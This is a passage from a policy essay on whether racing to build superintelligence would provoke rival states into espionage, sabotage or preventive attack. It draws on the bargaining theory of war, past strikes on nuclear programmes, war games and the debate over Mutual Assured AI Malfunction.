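The Manhattan Project, the obvious precedent, was secret but still leaked key information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Even with the stolen information, the Soviets had to produce plutonium before they could build a bomb. A thief could use a stolen AI model far sooner because there would be no comparable material to produce.

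A stolen model still needs chips to run on. If two states have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage, especially if the copies are doing AI research. A single theft of weights would erase the lead that day, but a state with many more chips might then pull ahead again. A rival that kept stealing weights, or that also stole the methods, would be much harder to stay ahead of.

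### Imitation and the size of the American lead

A follower can learn a lot without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some advances, such as the idea of a model that reasons before it answers, are easy for outsiders to spot and work out how to reproduce. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. This requires only access to the stronger model, and American companies sell such access.

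Several groups have measured how far behind the followers are, usually by testing *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are currently Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how long ago the best closed models could do what the best open-weight ones can do now. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same comparison for hacking. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading Chinese models.

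| Who measured it, and when | What they compared with the best closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, overall | about 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

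The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own paper puts V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, while CAISI says eight. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 did about as well as a model released five months earlier. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been the best of its time.

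Epoch's overall figures come from its Capabilities Index, a combined score that can hide a big gap in one skill. Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, although the private testers may have run the open models through services that made them perform worse.

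AISI's figures cover only hacking, and the networks it simulates have no defenders. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. But it warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test suggests they may struggle to do so. AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could write attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it failed at the hardest levels. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason.

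All these figures compare the follower with the leader's past, so a six-month gap means that the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. The follower will reach the leader's current level in six months only if it moves as fast as the leader did. At half that speed, it will need a year. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. Tests of released models also miss any progress that either side has kept private.

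Export controls on chips probably prolong the lead, but they haven't stopped China from following closely. China owns 1.12 million chips, less than 6% of the total, according to Epoch data reported by Koopmanschap and Barten. Chinese companies responded to the shortage by building dozens of open models on "good enough" technology, DW reports. DeepSeek trained competitive models with about a tenth of the usual computing power, partly through better algorithms. Its famous $5.6 million training cost covered only the final run, though, and analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

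The controls may matter more if AI progress comes to depend mainly on automated research. A country with few chips can copy a method or a model, but it can't run as many AI researchers or experiments as a country with many. At that point, looser controls would give away an advantage that China couldn't easily get by spying.

On present evidence the American lead is between four and eight months, well short of the one to three years that Aschenbrenner had in mind. A national project could lengthen the lead by keeping its models to itself, since rivals couldn't distil a model they couldn't access. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow, which suggests how much this might add to the lead. But a project that sold nothing would give up the revenue that now pays for chips, and the government would have to replace it.

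### The espionage dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing state is in trouble whether or not its security works. If rivals can spy on the project, they can keep pace with it, and the state may pay for their research as well as its own. If they can't, they will fall behind and may use force to stop the project.

Neither half of this dilemma always holds. A rival can keep pace by stealing only if it has enough chips to use what it steals. A rival that fails to steal anything won't necessarily attack, since it would have to think war was better than coming second.

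Finding a project and copying it are very different tasks, but the dilemma also treats them as one kind of spying that either works or doesn't. In one way, the difference makes the problem worse. No amount of security will hide a gigawatt of cooling equipment, but a determined state might be able to protect its model weights from theft. So a state that spends heavily on security will probably end up with a project that its rivals can see but can't copy, and they will know that they are losing and have no covert way to catch up.

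The state could try to reassure its rivals by letting outsiders check what its data centres are used for, while still guarding its weights and methods. That would help if the outsiders found a project to cure cancer, but if they found a race to superintelligence, the rivals would have more reason to worry than before. Inspections can therefore reassure rivals only if the state isn't racing.

Keeping rivals uncertain isn't much safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A rival that can't tell who is ahead may relax or assume the worst. Katzke and Futerman allow that it might also hold back because it expects to win, but they say this requires a dangerously close race that leaves no time to spare for safety.

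Strong security has another drawback. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer seeking the highest levels of protection would need isolated buildings with shielding against stray signals, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and that it might not manage this without the government's help. Katzke and Futerman expect such measures to put off some of the best researchers and to concentrate the project in fewer places, so that a single attack could do far more damage. American AI companies now work from many sites, so a rival would have to attack many of them to stop progress. The state could build several equally secure sites, but each would need its own guards and vetted staff, and would give spies another way in.

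## Why a nuclear-armed rival might attack, and how likely that is

A rival that sees a superintelligence project it can't copy can accept second place, negotiate or use force. Katzke and Futerman think a race would make force a serious possibility, because a nuclear-armed state may risk war to stop a project that could defeat its deterrent.

A *preemptive attack*, in the strict sense, is one a state makes because it believes its enemy is about to strike. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to strike now. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for attacks on a project before it produces superintelligence, but most of those would be preventive. A government considering such an attack has to predict how powerful an unfinished AI system will be and what its owner will do with it. This gives it less to observe than a general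 who sees tanks gathering at the border, who can count them even if he misjudges their purpose.

An attack could lead to a limited war, in which each side holds back some of its weapons or spares some targets, or a general war, in which both nuclear powers use whatever they have. Katzke and Futerman accept that a general war would be as bad for the rival as losing the race. They argue that the rival might instead try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope that the American reply would be limited too. They think having a non-nuclear option may even make an attack more likely, because it looks less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

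### How a shift in power can cause a war

War costs both sides lives and money, so two governments that could foresee its result would do better to agree to a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, asked in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", why rational governments sometimes fail to agree. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it once it has become stronger.

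Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes due this year and 90 in later years. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything but loses 15 to the war whatever the outcome, so fighting is worth 35 to it. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 5%. It would then lose far more from a war than it could expect to gain, so the rising state will have no reason to give it anything. Today the rising state can hand over only this year's 10, and the declining state can't rely on its promises about the other 90. The declining state therefore does better by fighting, even though both states know all the facts and a peaceful split would spare them both the losses of war.

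A small shift doesn't have this effect. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 48%, then fighting next year will still be worth about 28 to it, and the rising state will have to leave it at least that much. Adding this year's 10 gives the declining state 38, which is more than it would get from war now. Robert Powell developed the point in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), where he traced several seemingly different explanations of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

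Superintelligence, as advocates of racing describe it, would cause about the largest and fastest shift in power imaginable. Even if the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China after an American victory were sincere, China would have to rely on the goodwill of a country it could no longer resist.

The example also makes fighting look better than it is in the AI case, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute. Destroying data centres would only delay a project, and a war between nuclear powers could do far more harm than the 15 assumed in the example. The theory explains why a rival would be tempted to attack, but it doesn't predict how often it would do so.

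It is unclear which state would attack. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually start with a dominant military power that expects a steep decline. On his account, Germany's leaders went to war in 1914 because they wanted to fight Russia before it became too strong, though many historians emphasise other causes. China isn't the dominant power today, so Copeland's theory better fits an attack by the United States, if it came to believe that China was about to take its lead.

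### What would make an attack look worthwhile

The fullest application of this theory to AI is a study by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discuss AGI rather than superintelligence, and ask about its political effects if progress continues. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the final version of their study:

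1. The expected shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. If AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance, that state may think it has to act now or never.
2. The effectiveness of an attack. A project that depends on a few enormous data centres is much easier to stop than one with many sites and spare capacity.
3. The cost of an attack. Against a nuclear power, this includes the risk of a general war.
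4. Whether conflict seems inevitable. Leaders may fear either a later war or a stronger rival whose demands they would have to accept. If they expect to live with the rival peacefully, they have much less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for how such a war might start and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" (quoted by Clark), and especially if they also expect the first mover's advantage to last. Leaders who accept the argument for racing would hold these beliefs.

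They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising because most of the debate is about a state that attacks out of desperation because it is losing the race. A state that already has AGI knows that it is possible, and may have better means of attack and defence than its rival. It may also have more to gain, because stopping its only serious competitor could make its lead permanent.

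A simple rule combines most of these variables. An attack makes sense to a government if:

belief × share removed × loss > expected cost

*Belief* is the probability, in the government's view, that the rival's project will lead to dominance. *Share removed* is the fraction of that risk an attack would eliminate, and *loss* is how bad it would be to live under the rival's dominance. The expected cost of attacking includes the chance of escalation. Suppose the loss is 100, an attack removes 0.3 of the risk and the expected cost is 5. If the government's belief is 10%, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, which is less than 5, so it doesn't attack. At 50%, the benefit is 15, so it attacks. It breaks even at about 17%.

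The loss of 5 is far too low if a limited attack could turn into a nuclear war. Suppose a government loses 5 if the attack stays limited and another 100 if it leads to nuclear war, making the war as bad as domination. Each percentage point of escalation risk then adds 1 to the expected loss. The table shows how much of this risk a government could accept before an attack stopped making sense.

| Belief in the rival's coming dominance | Attack removes 10% of the risk | Attack removes 30% | Attack removes 60% |
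|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no attack | no attack | 1% |
| 50% | no attack | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 22% | 49% |

These numbers are made up, but they show how much the decision depends on whether an attack would work. Even a government that is almost sure of defeat should accept very little risk of escalation if an attack would barely slow the rival down, but a frightened government could rationally accept a very high risk if an attack would probably stop the project. The numbers also overstate the case for attacking, since many leaders would consider a nuclear war worse than foreign domination.

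The rule also reveals a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument. They say that the United States could race without much risk of war if its nuclear-armed rivals hadn't yet understood the importance of superintelligence, but that it would then have no reason to race. This treats understanding as all or nothing, when a government can take superintelligence seriously enough to spend money on it but not enough to start a war. Suppose that building its own superintelligence would cost a rival 2 and also remove 30% of the risk. With a belief of 10%, the rival would join the race, because 3 is more than 2, but it wouldn't attack, because 3 is less than 5.

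Katzke and Futerman could reply that this gap closes as the race goes on. Each success by the front-runner makes its future dominance seem more likely to the rival, and a rival that was content to compete when it put the chance at 10% may think differently at 50%. On this view, the danger comes late in the race, when the front-runner has already spent a great deal and least wants to stop.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists several reasons a government might go to war against its country's interest. Leaders make mistakes under stress, they may benefit from a war while others suffer its harms, and national pride can make them unwilling to give up any sovereignty. The same failings could also lead a government to overlook the danger of a rival building superintelligence and do nothing.

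### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on other countries' nuclear weapons programmes are the nearest precedent. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States dropped heavy bombs on the deeply buried plant at Fordow. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

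After Israel's raid, Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and didn't retaliate. Holding back was easier because Israel said nothing publicly about the raid until 2018. Iran, when it was attacked, fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. Limited attacks can therefore stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman suppose an attacker would hope. But neither Syria nor Iran could threaten Israel or the United States with nuclear destruction.

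A state will also find it hard to know in advance how much of the risk an attack will remove, and it can misjudge this even afterwards. The raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then set up a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had made Saddam Hussein more determined to get the bomb. After the American strikes on Iran, an early intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed the programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years.

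Two attacks that never happened may be more relevant. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and sounded out Moscow about cooperating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, partly because a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks. China tested its bomb the following month. Under the rule, the expected loss from a Chinese bomb was too small to justify attacking. A president who believed the argument for racing would expect an enormous loss from a Chinese superintelligence, so the restraint of 1964 is only modestly reassuring.

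In 1969, after fighting broke out on the border between China and the Soviet Union, the Soviets considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react. China had only a few nuclear weapons and little ability to deliver them against Soviet cities, but the Soviets didn't attack. Historians disagree about how seriously the Soviets considered a strike, and fear of a long war with a huge country and of the American reaction may have mattered as much as China's bombs.

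In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

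The United States and China fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. If the pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one, which fits both Copeland's theory and the finding about monopolies. The pattern may not carry over, because the study excluded targets that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

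There is no clear case of a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme just to stop the rival from growing stronger. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack, though. In May 2025 India struck air bases and other targets in Pakistan, Pakistan struck back, and they agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Both governments had reason to expect that the other wanted to avoid its own destruction, and neither was trying to permanently shift the balance of power. An attack on a superintelligence project would have a much bigger aim, so the defender might find it harder to believe that the attacker would stop after hitting the project.

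### What happens in war games

Researchers have tried to fill the gap in the historical record with games. Katzke and Futerman cite a paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. Runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. The paper's explanation is that, without a treaty protecting their autonomy, other states could see the leader's use of radically transformative AI as an existential threat.

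The result shows that informed people can talk themselves into such an attack fairly easily, but it doesn't give the probability of a real one. The paper reports patterns that the people running the games noticed. The players knew that the game was about transformative AI, whereas government officials might spend years doubting that such AI was possible. Players also face no real destruction if a bluff fails.

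In RAND's games about how the American government might react to AGI, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence for Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs drive the risk. It also suggests that the people who most feared losing would have removed some of the checks that might stop a hasty attack.

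### Whether a rival would really do it

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may well dismiss it as science fiction. Training an AI model also looks like ordinary, harmless commercial activity, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over that.

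An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the rival's progress would probably not be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. In 1981 Israel had one reactor to destroy and wanted to do so before it was fueled, but an AI project has no comparable deadline. A government could therefore start a needless war by attacking early, or wait for proof until it was too late.

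These are strong reasons for doubt today, but some would weaken quickly in an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely if the other side's AI were evidently going through one. A few spectacular demonstrations could end the disbelief that now helps keep the peace. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a change in the balance of power. A president who believed a rival was about to gain permanent control would have a stronger motive than Kennedy had in 1962.

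Proof that the AI was safe would not reassure the rival either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the danger of preventive war doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. Beijing might fear an American superintelligence that did exactly what Washington wanted more than one that nobody could control.

Two states can also end up in a war that neither would choose. Rendall and colleagues worry that a secret cyberattack might leave its victim weaker than it realises, and so overconfident in a confrontation. This is a new form of Fearon's information problem. The attacker can't reveal its advantage without giving the victim a chance to repair the damage, so both governments may go into the crisis expecting to win.

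An open attack on American data centres seems very unlikely at present. Retaliation would be severe, the effect of the attack would be uncertain, and few governments seem to believe in a coming superintelligence strongly enough to take the risk. If an intelligence explosion became visible and a rival thought a limited strike could stop it, the chance of an attack would no longer be negligible. This is possible, but it would require a frightened government, good intelligence and a vulnerable target.

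### Taiwan

War could also begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

China could damage an American AI project without attacking American soil. Blockading Taiwan or destroying its chip factories would cut off much of the supply of new chips, and China could claim to be settling a dispute about its own territory. This might look less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation than firing a missile at a data centre in Texas. China would also lose access to Taiwan's factories, but export controls already deny it many of the best chips, so it has less to lose than it once did.

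A war over Taiwan would be a slow way to stop superintelligence, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. A project close to success could carry on. An attack would be most effective years before the end of the race, when China would have the least reason to be sure it was necessary. China would also risk war with the United States, which might defend the island. A Chinese government would be unlikely to take that risk over AI alone, but fear of falling behind could persuade it to invade if it already wanted to.

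War could also break out for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an internet forum post, criticises AI forecasts for assuming that any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI. It points to China's military build-up, its specialised invasion barges and its landing exercises with civilian ferries. The author, who claims no expertise on China, sees a decent chance of a conflict before either government takes AGI very seriously. Such a war would disrupt the race unintentionally and leave the United States and China trying to build superintelligence as open enemies.

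### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks that the slow approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she argues that states misjudge one another most in a long "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows who has what. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a state's efforts to protect itself can frighten its neighbours if they can't tell defence from preparation for attack. She writes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

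Kreps proposes shortening the dangerous period by moving quickly, but openly enough for governments to follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She also expects AGI to help keep the peace once it arrives. It could predict how sanctions would hurt an economy or whether a move in a proxy war would escalate the conflict, and warn leaders how the other side might interpret their actions. Governments could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test the forecasts.

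She is probably right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her remedy, openness, addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. It helps when rivals fight because they have misjudged each other. It doesn't address the commitment problem and may make it worse, since a rival that can follow the leader's progress accurately may learn that it is about to lose. A faster shift in power also worsens the commitment problem, because it leaves less time for bargaining. Uncertainty sometimes prevents war, since a government that doesn't know whether its rival is close to superintelligence has a weaker case for attacking.

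Kreps also describes a different technology and a different kind of race. Her AGI is mainly a tool for prediction and planning, and she expects it in 15 to 30 years. She wants states to treat it as shared infrastructure, whereas advocates of racing want one state to gain a decisive military advantage and keep it. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, argues the opposite, and his argument is stronger for a race to superintelligence. He argues that the speed of the competition is itself destabilising, and warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

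### How a racing state could avert an attack

Mueller's chapter in the same volume sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. *Denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed, *punishment* makes the consequences too severe, and *reassurance* makes peace more attractive. In the decision rule, denial reduces the share of the risk that an attack would remove, punishment raises the expected cost, and reassurance reduces either how likely the rival thinks it is to be dominated or how much it expects to lose if it is.

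Denial can mean hiding facilities, protecting them with concrete and air defences, or keeping enough spare capacity to survive the loss of several sites. A state can hardly hide its biggest data centres, so it would have to rely on the other two methods. Clark quotes the RAND study's recommendation of "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". Mueller has since developed the idea with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. They present this as a way to avoid disaster rather than to win the race.

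Resilience is probably the best available defence, because it works even if the rival is frightened and distrustful. In the example above, if an attack would remove only 10% of the risk instead of 30%, a government with a belief of 50% no longer attacks. But building and guarding many secure sites takes time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI. A rival might also respond by planning a larger attack, or by striking before the new sites were ready.

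The threat of retaliation is most credible against a large attack with missiles or bombers, since the United States would know who had launched it, and less credible against a limited or deniable attack. Mueller considers attribution an acute problem, because cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might all remain secret. The threat will therefore push a rival towards covert methods instead of persuading it to leave the project alone. It is also less effective against leaders who believe they are about to lose everything anyway.

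That leaves reassurance, such as Mueller's examples of transparency and agreements to share technology. It is the only one of the three that reduces the rival's fear, and it is the hardest to combine with a race. Because of the commitment problem, China could not rely on a promise to share the benefits after victory, so the United States would have to give China something while China could still enforce the bargain. It could, for example, offer access to the technology as it developed, or accept a limit on its own progress that China could check. Either would reduce the lead that the United States was racing to gain.

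The two sides also share dangers that might make such a bargain easier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games, then adds risks that build up as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. A rival that fears only American domination has a reason to attack the project or overtake it. If the rival also fears that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, it can't expect overtaking the United States to make it safe, and an agreement that slows both countries down becomes more attractive.

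## Whether the threat of sabotage can stop a project

A rival might stop a superintelligence project without attacking it, if the threat of an attack made the racing state hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, bases a policy on this idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its project.

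### The ladder from spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with advocates of racing that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else. They add that the state might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control.

The rival also has the means to interfere. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that most AI labs have remarkably lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They argue that a state that bids for dominance should expect sabotage and so will do better not to try.

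A government would start with mild measures and move up an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next one. It also shows the attacker whether the milder measure was enough.

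The paper proposes several ways to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they couldn't tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that might alarm a rival. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement they can verify.

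Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper under their article replies that it is both, since governments can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects and should keep it that way. A racing state that rejects the recommendation still has to worry that rivals could cripple its project.

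### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Governments under MAD threaten to use their weapons only after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before a project succeeds, when it may not have harmed anyone yet. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

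The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace held because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on the constant threat of first strikes.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAD works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive and will almost certainly reach their targets. Warheads don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They think MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

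Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. A state that sabotages a project isn't retaliating, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They add that the victim doesn't need to know who did it, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to invest in the project, whoever the saboteur is. The first point is right, but the second conflicts with their own escalation ladder. They want early, mild sabotage to communicate a rival's growing alarm, and a warning is of little use if the recipient doesn't know who sent it or mistakes it for a technical fault.

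Deterrence theory provides a fairer test, because it applies to threats of any kind. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the theory to list the conditions a threat must meet. The rival must be able to see the forbidden activity and say clearly what it forbids. Its attack must work, and the racing state must believe that the attack will come. The racing state must also stand to gain more by holding back than by going ahead.

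### Seeing the project in time

A rival will probably know where the biggest data centres are, but not what they are being used for or how good the developers' methods are. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

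The AI Frontiers essay describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was surging ahead, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. A government that fears the second mistake more than the first will lean towards attacking, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike first. More spying may not help, since a spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

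Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That's true, but a government that has sabotage plans ready can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has to improvise. They also expect inspections to help. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the threat of an attack would give a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a government may need the inspections to know which project to threaten. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

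A rival also needs time to act on what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis worries that it could take only days or weeks. A government that needs two months to confirm a report, one month to decide and another to carry out the sabotage could stop a process that takes a year, but not one that takes six weeks. The modest speed-up at Anthropic so far is some reason to expect the slower case, though later stages could go much faster.

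A late attack might not be possible. Mazarr points out that a state will be able to block an attack if it reaches superintelligence before the attack comes. A racing state therefore has a reason to speed up once it suspects that its rival is preparing to attack.

### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to draw the line at an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing such research. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a state can approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack.

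A rival that waits for full automation of AI research before sabotaging a project may wait too long. In Anthropic's index of its own research, Claude came to lead 26% of the work within a few months but did none of it entirely on its own, so such a rival would have had no reason to act. It might still have none if Claude led 60% or 90% of the work, when superintelligence could be quite close.

MIRI's essay explains the technical reasons an earlier line is hard to draw. Companies train general models, so a model that gets better at programming for customers will probably get better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from spies' reports.

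Hendrycks and Khoja think vague red lines can still work. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend that governments keep talking, so that each learns over time what the others won't accept.

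These comparisons have limits. The grid may have survived for other reasons, and a country whose power goes out at least knows that something has happened. With AI, the United States and China could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line, and no court could settle the question for them the way a court decides what "reasonable" means in a particular case.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival could monitor both more easily and would have far more time to respond. His essay cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, backed by countries willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But American companies already run enormous data centres, so an early line might require the United States to give some of them up. The threat would also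 be harder to believe, because few governments would risk a war over a data centre that might only be answering customers' questions.

### How much damage sabotage does, and how long it lasts

The best-known precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

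Nobody knows how long the Stuxnet cyberattack delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, who reviewed the evidence in 2013, found it circumstantial and inconclusive. Iran didn't give up, and within a few years it had many more centrifuges than before the attack.

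A loss of that size might barely slow an AI project. Suppose a cyberattack destroys 11% of the chips used for a six-month training run, and the developer carries on with the rest. If speed depends only on the number of chips, the run will take about three weeks longer. An attacker who corrupts the training itself might do more harm, but developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage.

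Chips may be harder to attack than centrifuges because they are spread over many sites, differ in design and belong to different companies. Once an attack began, operators could turn off the power to protect the rest. But AI projects are more exposed than Iran was in one way, because Iran could make its own centrifuges, whereas the best AI chips come from a fragile supply chain that an attacker could also disrupt. An attack that destroyed many chips and delayed their replacement could therefore do far more than Stuxnet did.

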